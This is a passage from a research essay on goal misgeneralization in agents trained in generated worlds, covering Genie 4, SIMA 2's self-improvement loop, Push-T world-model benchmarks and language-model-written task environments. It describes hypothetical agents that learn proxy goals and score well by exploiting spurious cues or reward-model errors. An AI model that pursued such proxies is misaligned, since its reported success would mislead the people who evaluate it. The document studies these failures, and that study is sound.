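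Google tested Genie 3 by giving a SIMA agent goals to reach in worlds the model generated. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes the company as saying that the model "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates what follows from the agent's actions. Therefore, if a red door appeared beside a key the agent had to reach, the agent's goal couldn't be the reason. The link would have to come from the prompt, or from what usually appears together in the model's training data.

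Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 October 2026, is less clearly separated from the task. Gemini, Google's family of general AI models, now works alongside it during a session. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, explains that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a prompt's main goal into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, keeps the steps on track, and revises them if the user asks for something unplanned. Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) quotes Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, who expects more of these hybrids, in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie simulates the result.

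In one robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation renders. A generator that receives the plan can shape the scene to fit it. If an agent practised in such a session, a drawer might tend to slide open when the plan called for it, however badly the agent pulled. This is conjecture, since Google DeepMind presents the experiment as an early exploration and doesn't report training an agent in it.

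Google DeepMind lists several limits of Genie 4. Objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around. The model has trouble with interactions among several independent agents, can't reproduce real places exactly, and often produces legible text only when the prompt contains it. The company says the model supports about a minute of continuous interaction, while Gangwar reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes.

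A person could notice most of these faults within a single world. Google DeepMind's list doesn't cover regularities that appear only across many worlds, such as keys that always lie beside red doors.

### An agent that learned from games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent built from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the company's smaller models. The agent receives video frames and an instruction such as "Go to the campfire". It responds with key presses and mouse movements, and can write out its reasoning or talk to the user.

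People shaped nearly all of SIMA 2's original training. Most of the data consisted of recordings of people playing in three research environments and seven commercial games. In some sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so the recorded instruction came before the action. The agent was then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with a built-in check for success. Contractors suggested most of these tasks after exploring a random point in a game, and the team removed any that a person couldn't finish in time.

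The SIMA Team next tried the agent in photorealistic cities and landscapes from Genie 3. It found its way to particular points of interest in many of them, although it had trained only in games and research environments. The team gave examples but no success rate. The evaluation shows that skills from human-made games can carry over to generated worlds, but it can't show whether generated worlds teach wrong goals, because the agent had not yet learned anything from them.

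### The self-improvement loop

In separate experiments, the agent learned from its own attempts, and Gemini models did two jobs that people had done before.

A Gemini model called the task setter proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out in the current state of the world. The agent tries, and the system records a video of the attempt. A second Gemini model, the reward model, scores the video from 0 to 100 using a written rubric, with 50 or more counting as success. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so without unnecessary actions. The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task setter can also receive the agent's results and assign more practice on weak skills.

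The team first ran the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had kept out of the agent's training. To measure improvement, it began with a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After repeated rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

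The same reward model produced both the training signal and these scores, so some of the gain could reflect behaviour that it overrates. But the team also ran the full loop, with the task setter choosing the tasks, and then had people instruct the resulting agent through the game's sequence of technologies. This agent got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. ASKA's rules determine whether a player can build a shelter, so this result is harder to explain as an error in the reward model's scoring.

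The team then replaced ASKA with Genie 3. It trained the agent in generated urban worlds and held out natural ones for testing. Most of the tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a candy store in training or a red mushroom in testing. The agent improved on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The SIMA Team calls this a first preliminary example of an agent learning inside such a general world model.

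Moving from cities to nature is a tougher test than trying more cities. Looking for shop counters, for example, wouldn't help an agent in a forest. But Genie 3 generated both sets of worlds, so any pattern common to all its output would be present in both. Suppose the agent had learned to approach the most brightly coloured object in view. That proxy goal could lead it to the lollipop in the shop and the red mushroom in the woods, and its score would rise in both places. The published results don't suggest this happened, but they can't rule it out. A plain brown mushroom with a red flower nearby would be a more informative test.

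### Where a correlation could enter

The person or program that writes the prompts can introduce a spurious correlation before the generator runs. In three of Google DeepMind's sample prompts for Genie 4, a watermelon rests in the centre of a stone plinth, a rowboat floats in the centre of a pond's open water, and a stream of pink satin winds through the centre of a meadow. These prompts were meant to show off the model, and a centred subject makes a good picture. A thousand training prompts in the same style would place nearly every target straight ahead of the agent. Someone could catch this fairly easily by reading the prompts or searching them for the word "center". But if a language model wrote the prompts, a person might never have read them.

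A starting image brings in the conventions of photography, since people usually photograph a subject from the front, in good light and with little in the way. Short sessions add to the problem because an agent with about a minute to act can only practise on targets close to where it starts, and many of those will be visible in the first frame. The agent could then learn to choose among the things it sees at the start and never learn to search the next room.

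The world model fills in whatever the prompt and the image leave open, such as what stands beside the lollipops or which wall the door is on. Like the line about taxis, parts of other sample prompts read like corrections made after watching earlier attempts. One prompt, for a crowded Japanese railway station, rules out a "centered symmetrical composition". Another, for exactly two axolotls, ends with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!" Nobody would make such corrections for worlds that go straight to an agent.

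Genie worlds are also harder to check automatically. In the research environments, a program could read object positions from the simulation. In commercial games, the SIMA Team's programs often read on-screen messages, such as a notice that the player had collected an item. A Genie world is a stream of images with no list of objects, and its text is often illegible, so a person or a vision model would have to find the doors and keys before anyone could count how often red doors stand beside keys. Google DeepMind evaluated Genie 4 for safety before release, but it describes those tests as a way to prevent harmful or malicious content. Researchers have measured the tendencies of other world models more directly, in simpler settings.

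The choice of tasks can strengthen or weaken a spurious link. The task setter proposes tasks the agent can probably achieve from where it is, which favours objects that are near and easy to see. A lollipop that has rolled under the counter is therefore a poor candidate, but it may be the case that shows whether the agent is looking for lollipops or going to the brightest shelf. The task setter also uses the reward model's scores to identify weak skills. If the agent keeps reaching the lollipop by going to the brightest shelf, the skill looks mastered and the task setter moves on to others.

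On the other hand, setting several tasks in one world can break the correlation between a cue and the goal. If the agent has to find a lollipop, then the till, then the exit of the same shop, it can't complete all three tasks by going to the brightest shelf. SIMA 2's loop allows this, because the task setter can change the instruction while the world is running. How much this helps depends on how varied the tasks are, and language models often repeat themselves when they write many. The SIMA Team doesn't say who wrote the tasks for the Genie trial, so it's unclear whether a person checked them.

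Finally, the reward model can misjudge an attempt. It might give 80 points to an agent that stops in front of a shelf of sweets with no lollipop on it. That would be reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization, but the two would be hard to tell apart because a Genie world has no independent record of what was on the shelf.

Even a perfectly accurate reward model cannot determine from a successful video why the agent went where it did. The rubric might make this problem slightly worse by rewarding directness. An agent that heads straight for the brightest shelf would score higher, whenever that shortcut worked, than one that checks every shelf for the lollipop. The team adjusted the rubric on a small set of attempts until its scores matched human preferences between pairs of them. After that, the loop could run without anyone watching.

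The task setter, the agent and the reward model all come from the Gemini family, so they may also share learned associations about where objects are found. If all three have learned that lollipops are found in candy stores, none is likely to test that pairing. The SIMA Team didn't examine whether this happens, and models from the same family don't always make the same mistakes.

### What might protect SIMA 2

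SIMA 2 has advantages over the small maze agents, which had to work out the goal from reward alone. It receives the goal in words and starts from a model that has learned what a lollipop is. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it identified the red house in its written reasoning and went there. The phrase wasn't a trained command, so the agent must have drawn on knowledge from before its game training.

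People can also check the agent's written reasoning. If the agent wrote that it was heading for the bright shelf, a reader could spot the problem without seeing the world. But the agent may not write down the cue that guides its movements. Giving an agent instructions in words doesn't guarantee that it will pursue the right goal either. For example, the robot policy π0 followed the camera angle instead of its instruction.

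SIMA 2 had also practised a wide range of tasks in ten environments before it entered a Genie world. Earlier goals can persist through later training, as they did in the two-stage maze agents, so if SIMA 2 had already learned to follow instructions, a short period in generated worlds might not change that. Persistence would help less if an agent did most of its learning in generated worlds, because it could pick up a proxy early and keep it just as long.

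### How far this training has gone

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, relied much more heavily on a learned world. Its world model learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft. The agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the model's predictions, then collected diamonds in the real game without having practised there. Collecting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so the agent must have learned a good deal that was true of the game. Researchers could run this test because Dreamer 4's world model imitates an existing game, whereas Genie's candy stores have no original in which to test an agent.

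The same advantage applies when a model copies a real object. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon built a simulated copy of a pedal bin so that a four-legged robot could practise opening it and throwing away soda cans. Anyone who suspects a flaw in the copy can compare it with the real bin.

Other groups are training robots in generated worlds that run on ordinary physics simulators. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026), which presents a system for building such worlds, cites results in which reinforcement learning raised success rates from 9.7 to 79.8 percent in simulation and from 21.7 to 75.0 percent on real robots. Any spurious correlations in those worlds didn't prevent a large improvement in reality. However, the real robots still failed a quarter of the time, and the success rate doesn't show whether they fumbled the right object or went to the wrong one. Unlike a stream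 of pictures, these worlds include a record of their contents that a developer can edit.

Training general agents across open-ended worlds is at an earlier stage. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) offers a large dataset and a training recipe that ends with reinforcement learning in a world model, but it describes general agents across diverse open worlds as "largely unexplored". Google DeepMind also still treats training agents in Genie 4's worlds as a future use, about a year after the trial with Genie 3.

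But access is widening. Google opened Genie 4 to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). A day later, it made the model available to developers, who can call it from their own programs (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*). Outside groups could now try to build a loop like SIMA 2's, though the short sessions would limit what an agent could practise.

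No experiment described so far has shown an agent learning the wrong goal from a correlation that an open-ended generator introduced unasked. Agents followed the wrong cue in CoinRun, the mazes and the robot tasks, but people had built those correlations or already knew about them. The generator in the SIMA 2 trial could introduce correlations of its own, but the SIMA Team reports no test for them. A direct demonstration would have to find such a correlation, train an agent in the worlds that contain it, and then break the correlation to see whether the agent still follows the cue.

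## World models that learn habits from their data: Push-T and related tests

Push-T is a simulated game in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface until it lies on a T-shaped outline. In recordings of skilled play, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A world model trained on these recordings ought to learn what each movement does, but it can predict the recordings almost as well by learning that agents approach blocks. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this habit and tested whether world models still work when the task requires different behaviour. They had the recordings, so they could compare what a model learned with what its data contained.

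### How a model can ignore the action

A world model of this kind receives a state s and an action a, and predicts the next state s′. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that s′ follows. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the recorded player chooses action a in state s. Someone who watched the recordings without seeing the controls would find that s′ follows s with probability

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da.

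This is the true outcome averaged over the player's habits. Each action is weighted by how often the player chooses it in state s, so actions the player never chooses there have no weight.

Training compares the model's predictions with the recordings, so it tests only the actions that the player took. If the player always takes the same action in a given state, the average recorded outcome for that state is the true outcome of that action. A model can then ignore the action it receives, always predict the average, and make no errors on the recordings. Nam and colleagues prove that such a model must fail elsewhere. If two actions lead to different outcomes from the same state, a model that makes the same prediction for both is wrong about at least one of them. Training doesn't expose this error because the action it gets wrong never appears in the recordings for that state.

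Real players vary their actions a little, but this only slightly penalizes a model for ignoring the action. Suppose an agent to the left of the block moves one unit right in 99 recordings out of 100, and one unit left in the other. A model that ignores the action and minimizes its squared error will predict the average movement, 0.98 units to the right. Its average squared error will be about 0.04. If the player had gone left half of the time, the error would have been 1. The habit reduces the error from ignoring the action by a factor of about 25, much as the rarity of exceptions in the red-door houses kept the error from ignoring the key small.

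Nam and colleagues looked for signs of this in LeWorldModel, one of the models they tested. They held a recorded state fixed, swapped in nine different actions, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. In Push-T and three other environments, the prediction changed less in regions where the goal most constrained the recorded behaviour. The model still responded to actions to some degree, so the results suggest a partial version of the collapse in the formula, though low sensitivity doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

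### From Push-T to Avoid-T

The researchers then changed the task to Avoid-T, in which the agent must go to one of four corner regions without touching the block. The physics is the same, and statistical checks confirmed that the positions, block angles and movements were each within the range of the Push-T recordings. Only the combinations were unusual, such as moving away from the block while already far from it.

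A planning program used each world model to choose movements. It proposed 300 sequences of 25 steps, used the model to predict where each would lead, and refined the most promising ones over 30 rounds before acting. Five of the world models used pictures as input. LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model learn to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and predict the next list. DINO-WM predicts from the output of a ready-made image network, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate pictures. For comparison, Nam and colleagues trained three predictors that received the exact positions of everything instead of pictures.

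All of them trained only on the original Push-T recordings. The table shows the percentage of planning attempts that succeeded. Stack-T and Anti-goal are two more variants. In Stack-T, the agent must lay the block across the outline to form a plus sign, and in Anti-goal, it must push the block away from the outline into a corner.

| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Anti-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
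| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 | 56.7 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 | 50.7 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| DriftWorld | 43.3 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 14.0 |
| IRASim | 5.3 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Three exact-position predictors | 89.3–92.7 | 99.3–100 | 54.0–70.7 | 76.0–81.3 |

Four of the five picture-based models did much worse on Avoid-T, where they had to steer away from the block, than on Push-T (the fifth, IRASim, already scored low on Push-T). Habit alone can't explain the drop, because the exact-position predictors learned from the same one-sided recordings and almost never failed. Much of it must come from how the other models handle pictures. Nam and colleagues point out that familiar positions in a new arrangement can produce an unfamiliar image, and that a model may represent positions in a way that misleads the planner. DriftWorld's short-range predictions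 were about 29 percent more accurate on Avoid-T than on Push-T, yet all of its Avoid-T plans failed.

The Sensorimotor World Model is the exception among the picture-based models, as it did as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T. It shares most of its design with LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to infer which action came between two successive states, which a model can't do if it discards the effects of actions. This extra training may explain the Avoid-T result, though it didn't help with Stack-T.

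The full benchmark has eight variants of four environments, and the results depend heavily on whether the agent has to touch anything. Four variants need only free movement: Avoid-T, a new route through a pair of rooms, moving a robot arm around a box without touching a peg, and moving a gripper without lifting a cube. On these, the exact-position predictors planned at least as well as on the original tasks. The picture-based models had mixed results. The collapse on Avoid-T isn't typical, since all five did better at avoiding the peg than at inserting it.

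The other four variants involve contact, and there the exact-position predictors also got worse. When the task changed from inserting a peg to pulling it out, their success rates fell from 71–74 percent to 17–25 percent. Poor vision can't explain that drop. Their prediction errors on Stack-T were 70 to 476 times as large as on Push-T, though the Push-T errors were tiny. These results show that a model can master the recorded task without learning reusable physics, but they don't establish whether the model ignored the action or had too few examples of, say, a peg sliding out.

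### Convincing videos and poor decisions

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) found in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* that whether a generated world looks right is a poor guide to whether a planner can rely on it. In one test, they used a simulated version of Language-Table, where a robot pushes a block across a table towards a target. The world model generated a video for each possible push, and a planner favoured the push whose video ended best. Regret is scaled here so that the best available push scores 0 and a random push scores 1 on average.

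The researchers controlled how habitual the recordings were. The recorded robot had a default action and departed from it in 25, 5 or 0.5 percent of clips. They then calculated a certificate, which estimates whether a planner can trust the model's comparison between actions. For a planner π and a fixed alternative action b, it is

Cert_b = E[û_π(x) − û(x, b)] − ε̂ ‖α̂_b − α̂_π‖.

The first part is the advantage that the model predicts for the planner over always doing b, averaged over scenes x. The second part is a penalty equal to the model's estimated error, ε̂, times a measure of how much the comparison relies on rare actions. Each α̂ is the probability that a plan takes an action divided by the probability that the recordings contain it in that scene. If a planner always chooses an action that appears in 1 percent of clips, α̂ is 100. The model passes if the certificate stays above a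 small negative tolerance for every alternative b. Without the average, the same formula applies to a single decision.

For example, suppose the model's error is 0.05, the default push makes up half of the clips, and the planner prefers a push that makes up 1 percent. The penalty is 0.05 × √(1/0.5 + 1/0.01), or about 0.5, so the model would have to predict a large gain to justify the rare push. If that push made up 25 percent of the clips, the penalty would be about 0.12.

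In the simulated Language-Table, 22 percent of decisions passed. Their average regret was 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. Kim and colleagues also selected the same share of decisions by video quality, measured by how closely the pixels matched the real outcome. Those decisions had higher regret than the others, 0.49 against 0.26.

Some of the certificate's success comes from distinguishing good training sets from bad ones. It passed 37 percent of decisions where a quarter of the clips departed from the default, but only 4 percent where one in 200 did. Within any one trained model, the certificate was less informative. Its rank correlation with regret was −0.40, while pixel quality was almost useless at −0.03.

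This is one of the few automatic checks on a generated world that has produced good results, and it doesn't require a person to watch the videos. However, both parts of the penalty depend on recorded actions. The ratio requires knowing how often each action occurred in each kind of scene, and the error estimate comes from held-out clips whose actions and outcomes are known. Ordinary video doesn't include a record of the controls. The original Genie had to infer them from footage of games, as Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) note in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. A certificate for such a model would therefore depend on inferred actions.

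The certificate also measures coverage of actions, not objects. If the recordings contained every movement in every room of the red-door houses, the certificate could pass by a wide margin even though the key still lay beside a red door.

### Which objects appear together

In *VMDT*, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven text-to-video models could show things without their usual companions or in unfamiliar combinations. They counted which objects, attributes and actions occurred together in the captions of 11,473 real videos. Half of their 250 prompts asked for two things that had never occurred together, and half asked for one member of a common pair without the other (a basketball and its hoop would be a typical pair). A vision-language model then checked five frames of each generated video for what should and shouldn't be there.

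Luma scored 82.9 out of 100 and Pika 77.3. Four open models scored between 33 and 38, and Amazon's Nova Reel scored 26.5. Luma and Pika did better on these prompts than on a set of difficult prompts without the twist, while the other five did worse.

The low scores overstate how often ordinary prompts would fail, because Potter and colleagues kept the prompts on which two other video models had done worst. They also report one score for both kinds of prompt. A model that draws a hoop after a request for "no hoop" may be reproducing a common pair or handling negation badly. The captions they counted weren't the models' training data.

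A designer who has noticed the red doors might try to remove them by adding "without a red door" to the prompt, but the test shows that she couldn't have relied on this with five of these seven models. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such requests better. The test gives little evidence about what a model adds when the prompt doesn't mention a feature, which is where a hidden correlation would arise.

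A vision model that checks the worlds for her could have the same weakness. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text and supplies the visual part of many larger systems. They used a version trained on 400 million captioned images. For each pair of words they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

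pmi(c₁, c₂) = log [p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) p(c₂))],

which is high when two words share captions more often than their separate frequencies would predict. This separates a rare pairing from a rare object.

They then generated 200,000 images, each showing the object CLIP had to name and a second object. CLIP's accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the pair's score (a correlation of 0.97). It was 14 percentage points higher for the most strongly linked 5 percent of pairs than for the least linked 5 percent. In a second experiment, pasting a small picture of an unrelated object onto a real photograph also lowered accuracy, by up to 10 points, so bad drawings of unusual pairs by the image generator probably don't explain the whole effect.

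Qu and Xie found a related bias in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and uses CLIP to process them. It tended to answer "yes" when a question involved concepts that often occur together, whatever the correct answer was. CLIP and LLaVA recognize images and don't generate worlds, so these results are not evidence about what a generator produces. But if someone used a similar model to count how often a red door stands near a key, it might make its mistakes in the few houses where the two don't appear together.

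### Habits in the physics and habits in the scenery

The Push-T and Language-Table results concern dynamics, or what happens when an agent acts, while the object pairs concern scenery, or what the agent finds around it. Scenery affects an agent's goal more directly. An agent that practises in a world with faulty dynamics will mostly learn to steer badly or to exploit the fault. For example, if the world carries it towards the block whichever way it moves, it may never learn to get there by itself, and it will look incompetent in the real game. A world with accurate dynamics but a red door beside every key can instead produce goal misgeneralization.

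In both planning studies, the researchers gave the planner its goal, so neither study tested what goal an agent would learn. When planning failed on Avoid-T, the planner still had the correct target but did not reach it. The studies of object pairs did not train any agents.

Faulty dynamics can also change the objects in a scene. Kang and colleagues trained video models from scratch on simple simulated scenes of moving shapes. In one experiment, every ball in the training videos was red and every square was blue. They then gave the model the opening frames of a video with a blue ball or a red square and let it continue. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the colour but changed the shape to match its training videos, so blue balls became squares and red squares became balls.

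In similar tests of other properties, colour consistently had the most influence, followed by size, velocity and then shape. When small balls were red and large ones blue in training, the models changed the ball's size to match its colour in all 202 tests. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule, and that colour counts most in determining which example is closest.

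This could undermine an attempt to teach an agent the right goal. Suppose a designer wants an agent to seek squares and has noticed that all her squares are blue. She supplies a starting image with a red square and a blue ball to create a distinguishing level. If the world model behaves like the ones in this experiment, the red square becomes a ball and the blue ball becomes a square as soon as the world starts to move. An agent that goes to blue things would again earn full reward, and checking the prompts and starting images couldn't reveal the problem. Nobody has trained an agent in such a world, and large commercial models may not fail this way because they learn from far more varied video than two kinds of moving shape.

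The order also differs from the one Brown and Young found in their maze agents, which usually weighted shape more than colour. A generator and the agent trained in it can favour different features, so knowing one preference isn't enough to predict the other.

### The case for larger and more varied data

There is good evidence that more varied training data weakens these habits. In a harder experiment, Kang and colleagues used scenes in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene combined four of eight kinds of object, giving 70 possible combinations, ten of which were held back for testing. When a model trained on six of the other combinations, people judged 67 percent of its test videos physically abnormal. This fell to 18 percent with 30 combinations and 10 percent with 60. The number of training videos also grew, from 600,000 to 6 million, so some of the improvement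 may have come from having more data rather than more variety. Model size mattered too. A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced 24 percent abnormal videos.

Planning improved in much the same way. Averaged over four sets of tasks, regret for Kim and colleagues' standard model was 0.69 when 0.5 percent of clips departed from the default action, 0.26 at 5 percent and 0.13 at 25 percent. At the lowest departure rate in the simulated Language-Table, adding 300 clips of poorly covered actions cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Adding 300 clips from the original robot, which still had its habits, cut it only to 0.38.

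Adding data from within the original training range helps less. Kang and colleagues also tested balls with sizes and speeds outside that range. Increasing the training set from 30,000 videos to 3 million made no consistent difference to the errors, which remained more than ten times as large as those within the range. In CLIP, the gap between common and rare pairs shrank only from 14.8 points in the smallest version to 13.4 in the largest. Further training on photographs with pasted objects cut the gap from 10 points to 1 on new photographs of that type, but made almost no difference on the generated images.

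Covering every combination of objects isn't realistic. The 21,718 words Qu and Xie kept in their analysis form about 236 million pairs, even before counting groups of three. Nam and colleagues argue that a model of dynamics doesn't need every combination. How an agent moves across an open floor depends on its position and action, not on the angle of a block across the room. A model that has learned this rule correctly can apply it beside any block. Contact is harder because more of the scene affects what happens next.

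Unlike the motion of a pushed block, which follows physical laws, the arrangement of scenery follows no fixed rule that a generator could discover. It can only learn how often things appear together, such as keys and red doors. If keys lie near red doors in most of its training videos, more videos of the same kind will make it reproduce that link more faithfully.

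## Tasks and environments written by language models: how varied they are

Many generated worlds are programs instead of videos. A language model writes code for a physics simulator, a set of imitation apps or a folder full of files, and an agent practises in the result. Like a video model, a language model tends to put together things that usually appear together in its training data. But a world made of code includes a record of where everything is, so a spurious correlation should be easier to find than in a video. Researchers who build these worlds have mostly measured how much the worlds differ from one another rather than looking for such correlations.

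### How OMNI-EPIC writes its own tasks

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used language models to invent an open-ended series of tasks for a simulated robot. The models also wrote the world, the reward and the test for success, whereas Gemini proposed tasks for SIMA 2 in worlds that already existed.

The process starts with an archive of three tasks. A program picks a task at random, finds similar ones that the robot has learned or failed to learn, and gives Claude 3 Opus up to five of each. Claude describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting, then turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. If the code doesn't run, Claude gets the error message and tries again. GPT-4o compares the finished task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new.

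The robot, which can drive, turn and jump, trains on each accepted task for 2 million steps, starting from the policy for the most similar task already learned. A language model also writes the code that checks whether the robot has learned the task. In one run, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected one. Fifty people who watched videos of the attempts agreed with the success checks 72.7 percent of the time.

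To measure variety, Faldor and colleagues ran OMNI-EPIC for longer without training any robots. They put each task's description and code through an embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. They reduced every list to two numbers, placed the tasks on a 50-by-50 grid and counted the occupied squares. OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more squares than a version without the archive or one without the judgements of interest. In shorter runs with training, it also produced more tasks that were new, learnable and interesting, and that count was still rising when the runs ended.

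These comparisons show that the archive and the filter add variety. They don't test whether an incidental feature stays correlated with the goal, and the published tasks contain several such correlations. In one task, the robot must push a red ball into a red goal and a blue ball into a blue goal. The red ball and goal are on the robot's right, and the blue ones are on its left, so a robot could succeed by pushing each ball into the goal on the same side, without using colour. In a search-and-rescue task, the person is always in the same room, and Claude's description includes the line "Its location is fixed for now."

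The destination is also often straight ahead of the robot, as in the code for two bridge crossings and a wall climb. One of the example programs given to Claude has the same layout, so Claude may have copied it. In other tasks the position varies; for instance, a tower of blocks that the robot must knock over appears at a random spot.

The two-ball task contains a spurious correlation that a language model introduced without being asked. It hasn't misled a robot, because no robots were trained in the run that produced it. When Faldor and colleagues did train robots, they trained a separate policy for each task and didn't test those policies on other tasks. They do mention that a robot trained with particular colours may fail in a world that differs only in its colours.

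### How much language models repeat themselves

The best-known measurements of how similar language models' outputs are come from ordinary chatbot answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as one for a motto for a self-help page. They chose 100 and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. They scored the similarity of each pair of answers with the same embedding model OMNI-EPIC used. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers would score 1.

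When a single model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, note that answers to the same request share a topic and a style, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. Pairs of metaphors with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Some repetition remains after allowing for this, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did. Neither study has a usable set of human answers for comparison.

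Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers used a river. The rest used dozens of other images, such as a sculptor or a pickpocket. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, so this result is close to a worst case. Still, it has the same pattern as the red-door houses, with one strong default and a few exceptions. If a model has similar defaults when it lays out a house or a file system, a spurious correlation could arise without any unusual fault in the generator, but neither study measured this.

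### Generated apps, websites and terminals

Developers already generate large numbers of worlds for software agents, and they control variety in different ways. *Agent World Model* (2026) starts from 100 popular websites and expands them to 1,000 scenarios. It drops any new scenario whose embedding is too similar to that of an existing one (the threshold is 0.85) and limits how many come from common categories such as online shopping. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) build tool environments by branching out from broad domains. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes other systems that plot how widely topics are spread or use clustering to pick varied starting code. It also warns that agents may overfit to surface patterns if their environments are too alike.

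Tasks for terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer, are harder to supply because each needs a working environment, an instruction and a way to check the result, all created together (*SETA*, 2026). *Endless Terminals* (2026) generates such tasks without human annotation and discards about half of the candidates. The remaining tasks tend to resemble programming contests more than the vague requests of real users. *Tmax* (2026) describes these tasks as largely file manipulation and reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved over 90 percent of them on the first try. *Terminal-World* (2026) built 5,723 environments from agent skills, while *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) built 602 from scratch and can generate new ones that target an agent's weaknesses.

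Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled study, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 imitation apps, with 458,752 tasks. They set the variety in advance, rather than scoring it afterwards, by choosing the number of apps, instructions per app and databases per instruction, and the amount of distracting data. They then trained 849 models on different mixtures to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts.

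Szot and colleagues found that one database per instruction worked best with up to 512 training examples. Beyond 4,096 examples, four databases per instruction worked better than the same number of examples spread over more instructions. They also compared two recipes with 32,768 tasks each. The recipe with fewer instructions but more apps, databases and distracting data raised a small model's success on a difficult outside test from 38.4 to 45.0 percent, though the largest model gained only 0.3 points.

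Reusing an instruction with a new database is close to making a counterfactual world, a copy of a level with only one feature changed. If the right record moves between databases, the agent can't rely on its position. But the same language model writes every database, and it may put the right record in a similar place each time.

### When the right file is usually in "data"

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 tasks in which an agent must find a company's current price list and update it. In 950 of the tasks, the current list is in a folder called "data". In the other 50, it is in another folder, and "data" contains an outdated list. An agent that checks the dates completes all 1,000 tasks, while one that edits whatever list it finds in "data" completes 950.

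Opening "data" first is a sensible habit if the agent then checks the file, but it becomes a proxy goal when the agent stops checking. In an office where "data" holds the current price list only three times in ten, the success rate of an agent that doesn't check falls from 95 to 30 percent, because it still updates prices competently but often in the wrong file.

The evidence on whether an agent would learn this is mixed. Yang and colleagues planted irrelevant cues in factual questions and varied how reliably one cue went with those questions. When 80 to 100 percent of the cue's appearances were in factual questions, it raised needless web searching on maths problems by 8 to 22 percentage points. At 70 percent or less, the increase was about 2 points at most. A 95 percent link falls well within the higher range, but each result comes from a single training run.

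On the other hand, an agent that searches needlessly often still gets the final answer right, so it may lose no reward, whereas one that edits the wrong file always does. Agents in CoinRun also lost the reward whenever they missed the coin, and exceptions in just 2 percent of levels made a large difference there. By that standard, 50 exceptions in 1,000 (5 percent) might be enough.

The meaning of a cue also affects how easily a model learns it. When Yang and colleagues put tags associated with programming on the factual questions, needless searching rose by at most 3.5 points, far less than with the tag that looked like a web index entry. "Data" is a natural name for a folder of company files. If the finding extends to folders, correlations written by a language model may be unusually easy for another language model to learn, because they tend to make sense.

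### Other cues an agent could use

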